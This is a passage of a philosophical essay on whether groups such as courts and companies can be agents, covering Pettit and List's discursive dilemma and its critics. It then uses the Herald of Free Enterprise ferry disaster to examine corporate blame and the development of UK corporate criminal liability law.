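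The court could vote only on the conclusion, with each judge reasoning privately, and the defendant would win by two votes to one. It could instead vote on each of the reasons and apply the law to the results. It would then find that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. The defendant would be liable, although two of the three judges think this is the wrong verdict. The judges' views are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on the procedure.

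Neither procedure is clearly better. A vote on the conclusion respects what most of the judges think should happen to the defendant, but the court can't explain its ruling by saying that there was no contract or that the defendant kept it, because most of the judges reject each of those claims. A vote on the reasons produces a ruling that later courts can follow, but most of the judges disagree with the result.

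Sometimes every member rejects the group's decision. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of their Own*, imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. One worker thinks the guard wouldn't work, another thinks the danger is slight, and the third thinks they can't afford it, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of them say yes on each point, so if the chair takes a vote on each point and derives the decision from the results, the company buys the guard.

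Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can let its members' votes decide each question or make sure its answers are consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both. Voting on the reasons is one way to keep the answers consistent. Another is to keep the workers' unanimous "no" to the sacrifice and overrule the majority on one of the reasons, for example by declaring that the danger is not serious.

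### The List-Pettit theorem

Majority voting works well for a single choice between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only procedure that meets a short list of attractive conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight. List and Pettit start from May's result in a companion paper on aggregating judgments. Majority voting runs into trouble when a group has to answer several connected questions, and they wanted to know whether a better rule could avoid it.

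They consider a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, such as "there was a contract" and "the defendant broke it". The group must also judge whether both claims are true. A rule turns everybody's judgments into a set of judgments for the group, and it must meet three conditions.

- *Universal domain.* The rule has to work for every combination of views that the members might hold, provided that each member's own views are rational.
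- *Anonymity.* It must not matter who holds which view. If two judges swapped all their opinions, the court's findings would stay the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's answer to a question may depend only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. If two votes out of three are enough to accept one claim, they are enough to accept any claim.

Three more conditions concern the judgments that the rule produces.

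- *Completeness.* For every claim on the agenda, the group accepts either the claim or its denial.
- *Consistency.* The group never accepts both a claim and its denial.
- *Deductive closure.* If the group's judgments imply a further claim on the agenda, the group accepts that claim too.

List and Pettit proved that no rule can satisfy all six conditions. The case of the three judges shows why for a group of three. Exactly two judges support each of three claims: that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two judges support a claim, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which claim they support. So the court must accept all three claims or none of them.

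- If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because the first two imply that the defendant is liable.
- If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the defendant *is* liable. Deductive closure then requires it to accept that there was a contract, which is one of the claims it did not accept.

Universal domain rules out the last option, refusing to handle votes like these. The argument doesn't assume majority rule, so requiring two-thirds or unanimity doesn't help. Under a unanimity rule, the court would accept neither that the defendant is liable nor that the defendant isn't. A similar argument works for any larger odd number of judges, and an even number can split equally over a claim and its denial.

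Real groups must therefore give up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit think a group could drop any one of four conditions and still function.

A group can do without universal domain if its members' views line up. Suppose the members can stand in a row, in a fixed order, so that on every question everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority will then always agree with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three judges cannot be arranged this way, but discussion may bring some groups closer to it. A group can also drop anonymity and let one person decide, or let directors step in when the votes conflict. It can drop systematicity by voting on the reasons and deriving the conclusion from them, or give up completeness by leaving some questions open. Consistency and deductive closure are much harder to give up, because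 a group has to know what its decisions commit it to.

Systematicity, which requires the same rule for every question, is the most controversial condition, as List and Pettit admit. A court might reasonably think that questions of law and fact should come before the question of liability. But letting the rule vary between questions helps less than one might expect, since later theorems prove similar impossibility results without systematicity. A group that wants complete and consistent views cannot count on getting each one from its members' views on that question alone, unless its members' views line up or one person decides for everyone.

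### From the dilemma to group agents

Pettit's argument for group agents depends on what happens to groups that pursue a purpose over months or years, since a single inconsistent vote might be only an embarrassment.

He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide how much to spend on everything else. Suppose the party has three members and has ruled out borrowing. Anna wants the same taxes, more for defence and less for everything else. Ben wants the same taxes, less for defence and more for everything else. Carla wants higher taxes and more for both. Each member's budget can balance. But if the majority wins every vote, the party will promise to spend more on everything without raising taxes. To avoid ridicule, it will usually have to let its earlier votes decide the September question, and so commit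 itself to cuts that only Anna wants.

The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Any group that pursues a purpose over time builds up a record of judgments, which limits what it can consistently judge later.
2. A group that ignores those limits can't pursue its purpose effectively, and neither its members nor outsiders will take it seriously.
3. So it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members, or even all of them, reject.
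4. A group that reliably does this behaves as an agent does. It revises its views when they conflict, and acts on them in pursuit of its goals.
5. Whatever behaves in this way is an agent, unless there is some particular reason to think that the appearance is misleading.

Pettit finds no reason to deny that a group can have a mind of its own. A group isn't made of specially mental stuff, but neither is a brain. Nor does anyone outside the group steer it by remote control. Someone might object that counting the group as well as its members counts the same thing twice. Pettit answers that the group can't exist without its members but is still distinct from them, because it can hold a view that none of them holds.

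The worker-owners are his best example. When the chair announces that the company will give up the pay rise, no worker yet intends that they do so. They come to intend it only afterwards, because the company has decided. This makes it hard to explain every group decision as Bratman explains a shared intention, which begins with each person's intention that they do the thing together.

Pettit doesn't think this makes groups mysterious. If we copied all the members exactly, including their opinions and their readiness to follow the procedure, we would also copy the group's opinions. Philosophers say the group's attitudes *supervene* on facts about the members, which means the group's attitudes can't differ unless something about the members differs.

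He also argues that such groups are persons, in a special sense. An animal may have beliefs and goals, but a person can declare them and answer for failing to live up to them. Suppose an opinion poll finds that the public wants lower taxes, more for defence and more for everything else. We can't fairly accuse the public of contradicting itself, since every individual may have a consistent view and the public has no way of putting its opinions in order. We can accuse a party of it. But Pettit adds that groups do not perceive or feel anything, and that they are persons "of a bloodless, bounded and crudely robotic variety". (His conditions for holding a company to blame belong with the ferry disaster below.)

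### Figures of speech

The older view was that all talk of what a group believes or intends is shorthand. Pettit quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who held that we can treat a group as a subject "only by figment, and for the sake of brevity of discussion". Anthony Quinton made the idea more definite in his account of what it means to call the working class determined. On his account, a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe.

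Quinton's account is wrong about the worker-owners. They all oppose the sacrifice, so on his account the company opposes it too. But the company has decided in favour of it and is about to spend the money. Quinton could reply that decisions differ from beliefs, and that the company has only a decision. This is a better position, but it is no longer the view that talk about the group sums up what its members think.

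In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) distinguishes three ways group agents might be fictions and rejects all three.

Austin and Quinton treated a group's beliefs as an *expressive* fiction, a metaphor for what its members think. Pettit replies with the discursive dilemma, in which we sometimes ascribe to a group a belief that none of its members holds.

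In a *pragmatic* fiction, people treat the group as an agent when the agency really belongs to whoever speaks for it. Pettit finds this view in Thomas Hobbes, who thought a state speaks through its sovereign and an assembly through its majority. The view works well for a dictatorship, where the state's decisions are the dictator's. But Hobbes seems not to have noticed that majority votes can contradict one another, so a spokesman who simply repeated them would contradict himself.

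A *theoretical* fiction is a model. Scholars of international relations often treat states as agents with beliefs and goals to predict an arms race, without supposing that states really have either. Pettit, following Dennett, replies that if we can reliably make sense of what a group does by using such a model, the group really is an agent. This is the least secure of his replies, because even List takes that kind of success only as a good indication of agency, as Moen (2023) points out in *Groups as fictional agents*.

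### Who controls the vote?

Moen accepts the theorem but denies that it gives us a reason to believe in group agents. He holds that we should ascribe no more mind to a thing than we need to explain its behaviour. If the motives of individuals can explain what a group does, we don't need to ascribe a mind to the group as well.

He points out that individuals have more control over the result than a table of votes suggests, because whoever sets the agenda can often choose the verdict. The defendant wins if the presiding judge asks the court only about liability, but loses if the judge asks about the contract and the breach.

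Voters can also misrepresent their views. Suppose the court votes on the reasons, and Judge 1 mainly wants the defendant found not liable. Judge 1 believes there was a contract but can vote that there wasn't. The court then finds no contract by two votes to one, and the defendant isn't liable. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, every procedure other than a dictatorship can be manipulated in this way. Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for connected judgments.

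Strategic voting can even make a group deny something that all its members believe. Suppose that all three judges think there was a valid contract, but two of them think that the defendant kept it. Neither knows how the others will vote on the breach, so each votes "no contract" to guard against a finding of liability. The court therefore finds that there was no contract. If we treat the court as a single agent, this looks like a bizarre mistake about an obvious fact, and it makes sense only when we learn what the two judges were trying to do.

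This is a strong argument against explaining groups *only* from the outside, but a weaker one for the claim that the group has no view of its own. Moen would explain an honest vote on the reasons by saying the judge cared more about the reasons than about the verdict. That may often be true, but a judge may care a great deal about the verdict and still vote honestly because judges ought to. In that case individual motives explain every vote, but it would be misleading to say that anyone controlled the verdict, since most of the judges disliked it and none set out to produce it.

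Moen rejects the comparison with the brain because people act strategically and neurons do not. He is right that this makes groups easier to explain by their parts than brains are, since we can ask a group's members what they hoped to achieve. But whether something is real doesn't usually depend on how hard it is to explain by its parts. In another paper on group agency, Moen leaves open the possibility that we are right to hold some groups responsible. So even someone who thinks group agents are fictions needn't conclude that only individuals can be to blame.

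### Following a rule

Suppose three friends enter a competition to guess how many sweets are in a jar, and agree to submit the average of their guesses. They guess 300, 400 and 800, so they submit 500, which none of them believes. Nobody would infer that a fourth party believes it, because the friends have only followed a rule for combining their guesses. A sceptic can say the same about the court, where three people voted and the law determined how their votes were combined.

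Ludwig's account of institutions supports this reading. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, Ludwig (2017) offers a deflationary alternative to the view that a corporation has beliefs, goals and interests that are not those of the people who fill its positions. His account is based on what he calls status roles. A banknote has its function because people accept that it does. The same is true of a judge or a director, but unlike a banknote, they carry out their function partly by making decisions in that role. On an account like this, "the court found the defendant liable" reports what three people did as judges and what others, such as the bailiffs, must now do about it.

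It also becomes less puzzling that the court can "hold" what most of its members reject. Just as a barrister can argue from a client's innocence without believing in it, the judges can treat liability as settled for official purposes and still think it a mistake. The worker-owners all accept the procedure, so each may intend from the start that they do whatever the votes on the reasons require. That intention and the votes together explain why they buy the guard, even though nobody intended beforehand that they buy it.

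Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, makes a similar complaint about List and Pettit. When members' votes don't combine into a consistent view, she says, the natural conclusion is that the attempt to form a group view has failed, or that the members have agreed to go along with some result anyway. List and Pettit conclude instead that the group must develop a mind of its own, and Spiegel thinks they posit this mind only because their theory requires it.

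She also objects to their use of supervenience. We ask how minds depend on brains because we already have grounds to think that there are minds. But List and Pettit still have to establish that group minds exist, she argues, so they can't begin by asking how a group's mind depends on its members. This seems right. Supervenience shows that group minds would not be mysterious if they existed, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

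Spiegel's other suggestion is that when a rule fails to give a consistent result, we can adjust the conditions until it gives one the members will accept. Voting on the reasons is one such adjustment, since it gives up systematicity, so her suggestion is less of an alternative than it seems. List and Pettit agree that groups reach consistent results this way, but they add that the group's view on a question may then no longer match its members' views. Spiegel can explain why the members accept such a result, but accepting it does not make it their opinion.

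She is also unpersuaded by the argument that it is simpler to treat a group as one agent than to track everyone in it. She observes that the gas laws are simpler than a description of every molecule, but physicists can derive them from the behaviour of the molecules. The comparison also counts against her, because physicists did not show that nothing is really hot when they explained temperature by the motion of molecules. Similarly, explaining a court's decisions by the behaviour of its judges would not by itself show that the court decides nothing.

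List and Pettit also argue that we sometimes need group agents in order to hold someone responsible. Spiegel answers with the penalty of about five billion dollars that American regulators imposed on Facebook for privacy violations. The cost may fall on employees who lose their jobs and on investors who knew nothing about the violations. The example gives a reason to be careful about fining companies, but it doesn't show whether group agents exist. Spiegel is right, though, that a practical need for something can't establish that it exists.

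The best reply to the sceptics relies on how a group handles its commitments over time, not on the odd verdict. The friends with the jar have a rule for producing one number, and nothing else depends on it. A party has to remember in September what it decided in March, notice when its commitments conflict, and change one of them or act on what they imply. A group that does this repeatedly, on many subjects, is much more like an agent than a formula is.

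But it is people who remember, notice and change things. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents begin. Pettit thinks that a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it seems that only an agent could undertake this, and the collection isn't one yet. An individualist can easily answer that the people set up the rule together without being a further agent, just as the crew of the Enola Gay flew together. But then they can presumably keep applying the rule in the same way.

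Pettit could accept most of this. He thinks that each member must always decide whether to act in the group's name or their own, so he does not imagine a group mind taking people over. He would say that the members' reasoning together in this disciplined way is the group's reasoning. A functionalist like List would count the party's recorded commitments as beliefs. Ludwig could describe the meeting, vote and minutes in the same way but say that only the people there had beliefs. The theorem doesn't help us choose between these views, because it concerns how judgments can combine, not what it takes to have one.

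### What Margolis can accept

Margolis held that any truth in talk of a company's intention is about the intentions of people. The case of the worker-owners shows that this can't mean only the workers' intentions on the same question. To explain why the company is going to buy the guard, Margolis would have to mention what the workers think about other questions and their willingness to be bound by the result. He can treat the case like the senator's vote for war. Three workers raised their hands, and their company's practices made this a decision to give up a pay rise.

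He can't keep the simpler view that a group wants something whenever enough of its members want it. This matters for nations as well as committees, because Pettit (2023) also counts the bodies that govern societies and represent them abroad as group agents. A legislature can vote for a war, for lower taxes and against borrowing, with a different majority each time. If officials then cut pensions to pay for the war, they may be carrying out a policy that hardly any legislator supports.

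None of this bears on whether groups have interests. The guard will protect people from electrocution, but nobody can electrocute the company. Nor does anything go well or badly for a court when a defendant has to pay. Pettit, who says that groups have no feelings, gives Margolis little reason to change his mind about this. (Whether a company might have interests or feelings of some other kind comes up with Mitsubishi's apology.)

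If a court is an agent but has no interests, then Margolis's other premise, that only something with interests can act, is false. But he would conclude from the court's lack of interests that it isn't an agent, however carefully it keeps its findings consistent.

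## The Herald of Free Enterprise: blaming a company

Nobody at the company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise decided that the ferry should go to sea with its bow doors open, so the case differs from that of a committee that settles on a view its members reject. The ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with the doors open on the evening of 6 March 1987. As it gathered speed outside the harbour, water poured onto the car deck, and within minutes the ship had rolled onto its side in the shallows. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the number of dead at 193. The official inquiry had confirmed 188 deaths when it reported in September 1987.

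### From the car deck to the boardroom

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found failings at every level of the company.

| Who | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Assistant bosun | He was supposed to close the doors, but was asleep in his cabin. |
| Bosun | He was the last man on the car deck and left the doors open, because he had never thought of them as his job. |
| Chief officer | He was supposed to make sure that the doors were closed, but left the deck believing that the assistant bosun was on his way. |
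| Captain | He sailed without knowing whether the doors were closed. Under the standing orders, he could assume that all was well if nobody reported a problem. |
| Senior captain | He had not insisted on clearer orders. |
| Managers ashore | They turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. |
| Directors | They had not considered what orders the safety of the ships required. |

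The company had plenty of warning. Its ships had sailed with doors open at least five times before, once because another assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Managers knew about some of these incidents but didn't tell the other captains. When a captain asked for warning lights in 1985, one manager wrote on the memo, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" The company fitted lights to the Herald's sister ships within days of the disaster.

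Sheen thought that the chief officer's fault was the most immediate cause, but that the underlying faults lay higher up in the company. He wrote that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. He suspended the certificates of the captain and the chief officer. He had no power to punish the company, so he marked his disapproval by ordering it to pay £350,000 towards the cost of the inquiry.

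### Why the prosecution collapsed

An inquest jury found in October 1987 that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Prosecutors later charged the company with manslaughter, along with seven people ranging from the assistant bosun to senior managers ashore. By then the company was called P&O European Ferries (Dover), because P&O had bought its parent shortly before the disaster.

The company's lawyers argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. The judge, Mr Justice Turner, disagreed and let the trial go ahead. But in October 1990 he told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the prosecution then dropped its case against the other two.

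The difficulty was that a company was guilty of a crime like manslaughter only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was guilty of it. *The Curious Case of Ronald McDonald's Claim to Rights* (Smith, 2018) traces this rule to a shipping case of 1915. In 1957 the judge Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as its brain and ordinary employees as its hands. On this picture, the sleeping assistant bosun was a hand, so his fault was not the company's.

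The prosecution therefore had to show that at least one senior person had been reckless, which at the time roughly meant ignoring an obvious and serious risk. Turner thought the evidence was too weak. Experienced captains testified that it had never occurred to them that a ship might sail with its doors open. The company was partly responsible for this, since its managers hadn't passed on the warnings. The prosecution also couldn't add together the faults of several people to make one fault grave enough for manslaughter.

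The rule was much easier to satisfy in a small firm. In 1994 a jury convicted OLL Ltd, which ran an activity centre, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Its managing director, Peter Kite, had been personally responsible for safety and was guilty himself, so the company was guilty too. A large company could escape conviction because it had divided the same duties among many people.

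### French: how an employee's act becomes the company's

Peter French had already offered a way to attribute acts to a company without looking for a guilty director. He published the theory in 1979 and developed it in his 1984 book, *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. He argued that every company has a corporate internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising the company's decisions. The chart shows who holds which post and who reports to whom. Some rules concern procedure, such as who has to sign a contract. Others concern policy, because a decision counts as the company's own only if it fits the company's settled aims.

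The structure turns an individual's act into the company's act as follows.

1. An employee does something, such as signing a paper.
2. One event can have several true descriptions. Signing the paper may also be selling a ship.
3. If the employee followed the company's procedures and carried out its policy, the structure entitles us to redescribe the event as something the company did.
4. Under this new description, the reasons for the act are those in the company's policies and reports. The employee may have had quite different reasons.
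5. So the company acted intentionally, for reasons of its own.

French's example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. One executive might have voted for it because of a bribe and another to please the chairman. The company would still have joined to make money, because its policies and procedures set that purpose.

French's theory works well for the warning lights. The captains' requests went to managers with the authority to answer them, and the refusals fitted the company's practice of relying on its crews to do their jobs. So French could say the company refused the lights. It is harder to say that the company intentionally sent the Herald to sea with its doors open, since no policy called for that and no manager approved it.

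Garrett's *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility* describes one of French's two ways of assigning blame for unintended harm. French introduced it with a scene from *Hamlet*. Hamlet stabs through a curtain, thinking the king is behind it, and kills Polonius. He didn't intend to kill Polonius, but he struck without checking, so he was willing to risk killing someone other than the king. French held that people and companies answer for what they are willing to have happen as well as for what they intend. A company that let its captains sail without checking the doors is open to much the same criticism.

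French argued for the other principle when discussing the 1979 Air New Zealand crash on Mount Erebus. He held that someone who causes harm by accident and then fails to change their ways becomes responsible for the original harm, as if they had meant it. This suits the ferry company better than the comparison with Hamlet does. When one of its ships sailed with open doors in 1983, that could pass for one man's lapse, but this explanation was no longer plausible after several such incidents had brought no change in the system.

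### Danley and Velasquez: where is the agent?

In 1980 the philosopher John Danley objected that official structures seldom match the way companies actually make decisions. On the Herald, for example, the company's written instructions required the officer loading the car deck to make sure that the doors were secure, but in practice officers took this to mean making sure somebody was there to close them. If the written rules decide what counts as the company's act, the failure was the chief officer's alone, because he broke them. Danley added that, on that view, a company whose charter permitted only lawful business could never commit a crime. But if whatever employees usually do counts as company policy, French's structure no longer separates the company's acts from its employees' misconduct.

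French can say that a practice becomes company policy when the people in charge know about it and let it continue. This answers the objection about crime, because managers may allow fraud even if the company's charter forbids it. It also means that an employee who steals from the till against everyone's wishes isn't carrying out company policy. There will be borderline cases, but we find them with people too, as when we ask whether someone's rudeness was in character.

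Danley also doubted that companies intend anything in the ordinary sense. If following a decision structure were enough for intention, a chess computer would intend to win. He preferred to compare a company to a machine that a few people control for the benefit of a few, and thought we should focus on its designers and operators. List would accept that a chess computer has goals in a thin sense, so the objection doesn't show that companies fail to be agents in List's sense. But nobody blames a chess computer, so French needs more than a decision structure to get from agency to blame.

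Manuel Velasquez made a more fundamental objection in 1983. In outline, he argued:

1. Someone is morally responsible for an act only if the act originates in them. They must form the intention and carry it out by moving a body that they directly control.
2. A company has no body of its own. Whenever it is supposed to act, an employee moves.
3. So a company's acts never originate in the company.
4. So a company is never morally responsible for what it is said to do.

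Velasquez can accept that generals are responsible for battles in which they never fire a shot. A general gives orders with his own mouth or hand, so Velasquez can trace his part in the battle to his own movements. A company has no movements of its own to trace, since even the chairman's signature is a movement of the chairman's hand.

The Herald creates a different problem for Velasquez, because the ship sank after a failure to act: nobody closed its doors. To find out who was responsible, we have to ask who ought to have closed them or made sure that somebody would, and whether they could have, rather than whose body moved. Velasquez can answer that only people could have done these things. That may be true, but the argument then depends on who has duties and the ability to fulfil them, and no longer on who has a body. Pettit thinks that a company can have both the duties and the ability.

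Margolis can resist French without either objection. He can treat a manager's "no" as he treats a senator's vote for war, so French still has to show that calling it the company's refusal introduces a second agent.

### Pettit's three conditions

In his 2007 paper "Responsibility Incorporated", Pettit used the Herald to introduce the problem of blaming companies. He set out three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, which apply to both people and groups.

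- *A significant choice.* The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- *Judgment.* The agent can understand the options and get the evidence it needs to judge which is better.
- *Control.* The agent can choose on the basis of that judgment.

A small child may fail the condition about judgment, and someone with a severe addiction may partly fail the one about control. Companies face significant choices, and Pettit argues that they can also judge them, because any group that can vote on whether a plan is profitable can also vote on whether it is safe or fair. Many boards never discuss safety or fairness, but they could put them on the agenda.

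Control is more difficult, because everything a company does is done by people who control their own actions, which can seem to leave the company nothing to control. Pettit answers with the example of a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. One molecule triggered the crack by striking a weak point, but the boiling also explains it, because another molecule would have cracked the glass if that one hadn't. In the same way, a company can make sure that a job gets done by arranging for somebody or other to do it. Both the company and the employee who does the job are then in control.

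The ferry company seems to have met all three conditions. It had to choose whether to fit the lights, it had memos from experienced captains explaining why it should, and it soon showed that it could. Pettit's account of control also applies to the missing safeguards. A well-run ferry has a check so that someone notices if one man sleeps through the call, and the company could have had such a system but didn't.

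Even so, the flask example doesn't settle the matter, because we can explain the crack by the boiling without blaming the water. For the company to be to blame, its control must be guided by judgments about what is right. Pettit thinks that the company's votes and procedures supply those judgments, but Ludwig would again say that only the people involved make such judgments.

### Does any blame go missing?

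Even if the company was fit to be blamed, blaming it might be pointless if we could blame the people involved for everything. Pettit argues that sometimes we can't, because each of them may have a reasonable excuse, such as not knowing about the danger, being under pressure, or having good reason to rely on a colleague. The company may have no such excuse, since it could have made sure that somebody knew. If we blame only individuals, there will be a responsibility gap. Pettit adds that people would then have an incentive to organise themselves to profit from harm without anyone having to answer for it.

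He also thinks it can make sense to blame a group before it is fully fit for blame. Parents treat teenagers as responsible partly to make them responsible. Likewise, a company that knows it will have to answer for deaths may set up the safety committee it lacked. This is a good reason for blaming companies, but it doesn't show that the company deserved the blame, any more than the parents' strategy shows that the teenager was already responsible.

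Garrett denies that there are gaps of this kind. He accepts that companies are moral agents in a secondary sense, but holds that any blame a company deserves can in principle be passed on to individuals. Much of his 1989 paper concerns French's main example, a DC-10 airliner that crashed near Paris in 1974 because of a faulty cargo door. Work records at the manufacturer, McDonnell-Douglas, carried three inspectors' stamps certifying door repairs that nobody had made. French blamed the company's lax inspection procedures, and argued that the individuals' responsibility did not add up to responsibility for the crash.

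Garrett looks for the people behind the procedures. Two of the inspectors denied under oath that they had used their stamps to certify the work. Managers had promised Turkish Airlines that its planes would be in service within twelve weeks, though introducing a wide-bodied jet normally took an airline about two years. Either inspectors had certified repairs that they hadn't checked, or managers had approved the plane without making sure the repairs had been done. Someone had also set up the procedures or let them decay. Garrett concludes that French gave up too soon on finding individuals to blame.

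Garrett treats wrongs that develop gradually in the same way. Patricia Werhane had argued that the American telephone company AT&T discriminated against women and minorities through policies that many committees shaped over many years, so that a series of blameless acts might add up to an immoral one. Garrett replies that later managers could see the discrimination, especially once the civil rights movement had made it hard to ignore, and that they were to blame for leaving the policies in place even though they hadn't started them.

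Garrett uses Aristotle's idea of *akrasia*, or weakness of will (acting against one's own better judgment), to explain why blame seems to be left over in such cases. Managers who want to protect their standing may each ignore a mild pang of conscience. Because they share the same excuses, nobody challenges them, and the organisation multiplies the damage. The result can be a disaster so terrible that a person acting alone would have had to be wicked to cause it. When we look for somebody wicked and find only weak people, we conclude that the company must be guilty.

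This is a shrewd account of how gaps can be an illusion, though weakness of will doesn't seem to have been the main problem with the ferries. The managers who joked about the lights hadn't thought properly about the danger, and probably didn't believe deep down that they were risking lives. But people can be to blame for thoughtlessness too, so Garrett could widen his account to include it without giving up his main point.

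His general argument is less convincing. He says that a company can't know more, or be more able to act differently, than its individuals "taken collectively". Suppose that one employee knows the assistant bosun is exhausted, another knows that nobody checks the doors, and a third knows how quickly a ferry capsizes with water on its car deck. Taken collectively, they know that the ship is in danger, but no one of them knows it. The company may then be at fault for something that no individual could see. Garrett would look for whoever should have brought the three together. There will often be such a person, but he would need an argument to show that there always is.

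There were such people in the Herald case. The directors should have asked how the company kept its ships safe, and the managers who knew about the earlier incidents should have told the captains. So the failure of the prosecution shows a gap in the law, but it doesn't necessarily show that nobody was to blame. Manslaughter required a very serious fault in one person, but ordinary moral blame doesn't. We can blame seven or more people to different degrees for what they failed to do, even if none of them deserved to go to prison.

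Pettit could still say that the company's fault was much graver than any of theirs. Many of the bereaved saw it that way, and Sheen's phrase about sloppiness from top to bottom suggests something similar. An individualist has to take Sheen's phrase to mean that many people were at fault in related ways. I doubt that evidence from the case could decide between these descriptions.

### Who is the company?

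The inquiry confirmed 188 deaths. Thirty-eight of the dead were crew members, including some who had nothing to do with the doors. If the company killed the passengers, it is fair to ask whether these employees were part of what killed them.

Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, uses questions like this one to argue against corporate blame. He grants that some groups are agents, but denies that a large company is one. He imagines three pirates who seize a ship and enslave its crew. The pirates agree to turn south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. The pirates may well be a group agent, but the crew are not part of it, because they neither made the decision nor authorised anyone to make it.

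Strudler thinks most employees of a big company are in a similar position. When engineers at Volkswagen fitted cars with devices to cheat emissions tests, the people who installed windscreens and cooked lunch knew nothing about it. Pettit says ordinary members commit to standing behind those who speak for the company. Strudler replies that an electrician agrees to do electrical work for a wage and has no reason to promise anything more.

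Strudler thinks French's organisation chart doesn't help, because a chart can't by itself bind anybody. He imagines drawing up a chart that names Boris Johnson, the reader and himself, with a policy allowing him to commit crimes. If Strudler then sprays graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the three haven't done it together. Even real employment is a doubtful test. A gardener employed by Volkswagen to trim its trees would be acting for the company, but he might not be if he did the same work as an outside contractor.

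Strudler argues that if the company instead consists only of its managers, blaming it adds nothing to blaming them. So on his view the company is either a large collection of people that isn't an agent, or a small group whose guilt we can describe without mentioning the company.

This is a strong objection to the idea that every employee shares in what the company does, but French doesn't need that idea. On his theory a company is a conglomerate, whose identity differs from that of its staff, and blaming it implies nothing about the cook. A person can tell a lie without involving their feet. French could say that a company likewise acts through the parts that have the relevant powers, and that the other parts belong to it without being involved in the act.

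Blaming the company is also not always the same as blaming its managers. A new board may inherit an old wrong, as Nixon inherited a war, and P&O's directors would still have owed the survivors help in 1988 even if they had all joined too late to be at fault. Garrett can explain this without assigning further guilt, because he says that people who join an organisation and benefit from it take on its moral debts but not the blame for incurring them. Strudler's charge of redundancy is therefore a stronger objection to blaming a company than to saying it has moral debts.

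### Who pays?

Narveson's objection to punishing nations applies to companies too, because a company pays a fine with money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, wages or lower fares.

Punishment usually hurts innocent people. When a court sends a parent to prison, the children suffer, but we don't say that the court has punished them. The guilty parent suffers too, though, whereas if a company feels nothing, only bystanders suffer. (Whether companies might feel guilt or have something to lose is discussed with the case of Mitsubishi.) So the comparison with the parent helps only those who already think that something can go badly for a company.

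Strudler proposes that when managers commit crimes in their official roles, the company should be liable to pay but not be held guilty. He thinks it should pay because people who buy shares accept the risk of losing their investment through managers' wrongdoing. He admits that the fairness of this liability to shareholders needs a fuller defence, but thinks it is easier to accept than the idea of a guilty company.

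Defenders of prosecution reply that a verdict publicly condemns what happened, as well as transferring money. Strudler answers that condemning the company sends the wrong message when only a few people inside it did wrong, and that if we mean to condemn unknown managers, we should say so. His answer works for Volkswagen, where a group of people hid a fraud from everyone else. It is less persuasive for the ferries, because much of what was wrong there lay in how people's jobs fitted together, which a list of culprits would not describe well.

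A court can also order a company to change how it works. The criminologists Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite proposed that when an employee causes a death, a court should be able to order the company to prevent a repetition, and that prosecutors should charge the company if it fails. Their proposal resembles French's principle about failing to change one's ways. It doesn't depend on making a company suffer, and a sceptic about corporate minds could support it as a way to get directors to do their jobs.

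### How the law changed

In response to the Herald and several later disasters, Parliament eventually passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care, meaning that its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in the breach, but the prosecution need not prove that any single director is guilty of manslaughter.

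Jurors may also consider whether attitudes, policies or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged people to ignore safety rules. This closely matches what French meant by company policy. Under this Act, prosecutors could have put the standing orders, the ignored warnings and the memo about the lights before a jury as evidence of a single fault. Smith suggests that a company might in theory be held responsible even if nobody could trace the death to anything specific that an individual did. But the Act still requires senior management to be involved, which preserves part of the old rule, and the first company convicted, in 2011, was a small one.

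For other crimes, Parliament loosened the old rule but kept its logic. From 26 December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, a company could be guilty of fraud and other economic crimes if a "senior manager" committed them. The law firm Withers explains that the term depends on what people do, not on their titles. It includes people well below the board, since it covers anyone who plays a significant role in decisions about how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation is run, or who actually manages such a part.

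Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the senior manager rule to all criminal offences from 29 June 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, when a senior manager commits an offence within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that a company can't defend itself by showing that it had good procedures for preventing crime, and that it can be guilty even when it was the victim of its own manager's offence. TLT's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that the extension covers only conduct on or after the date it took effect.

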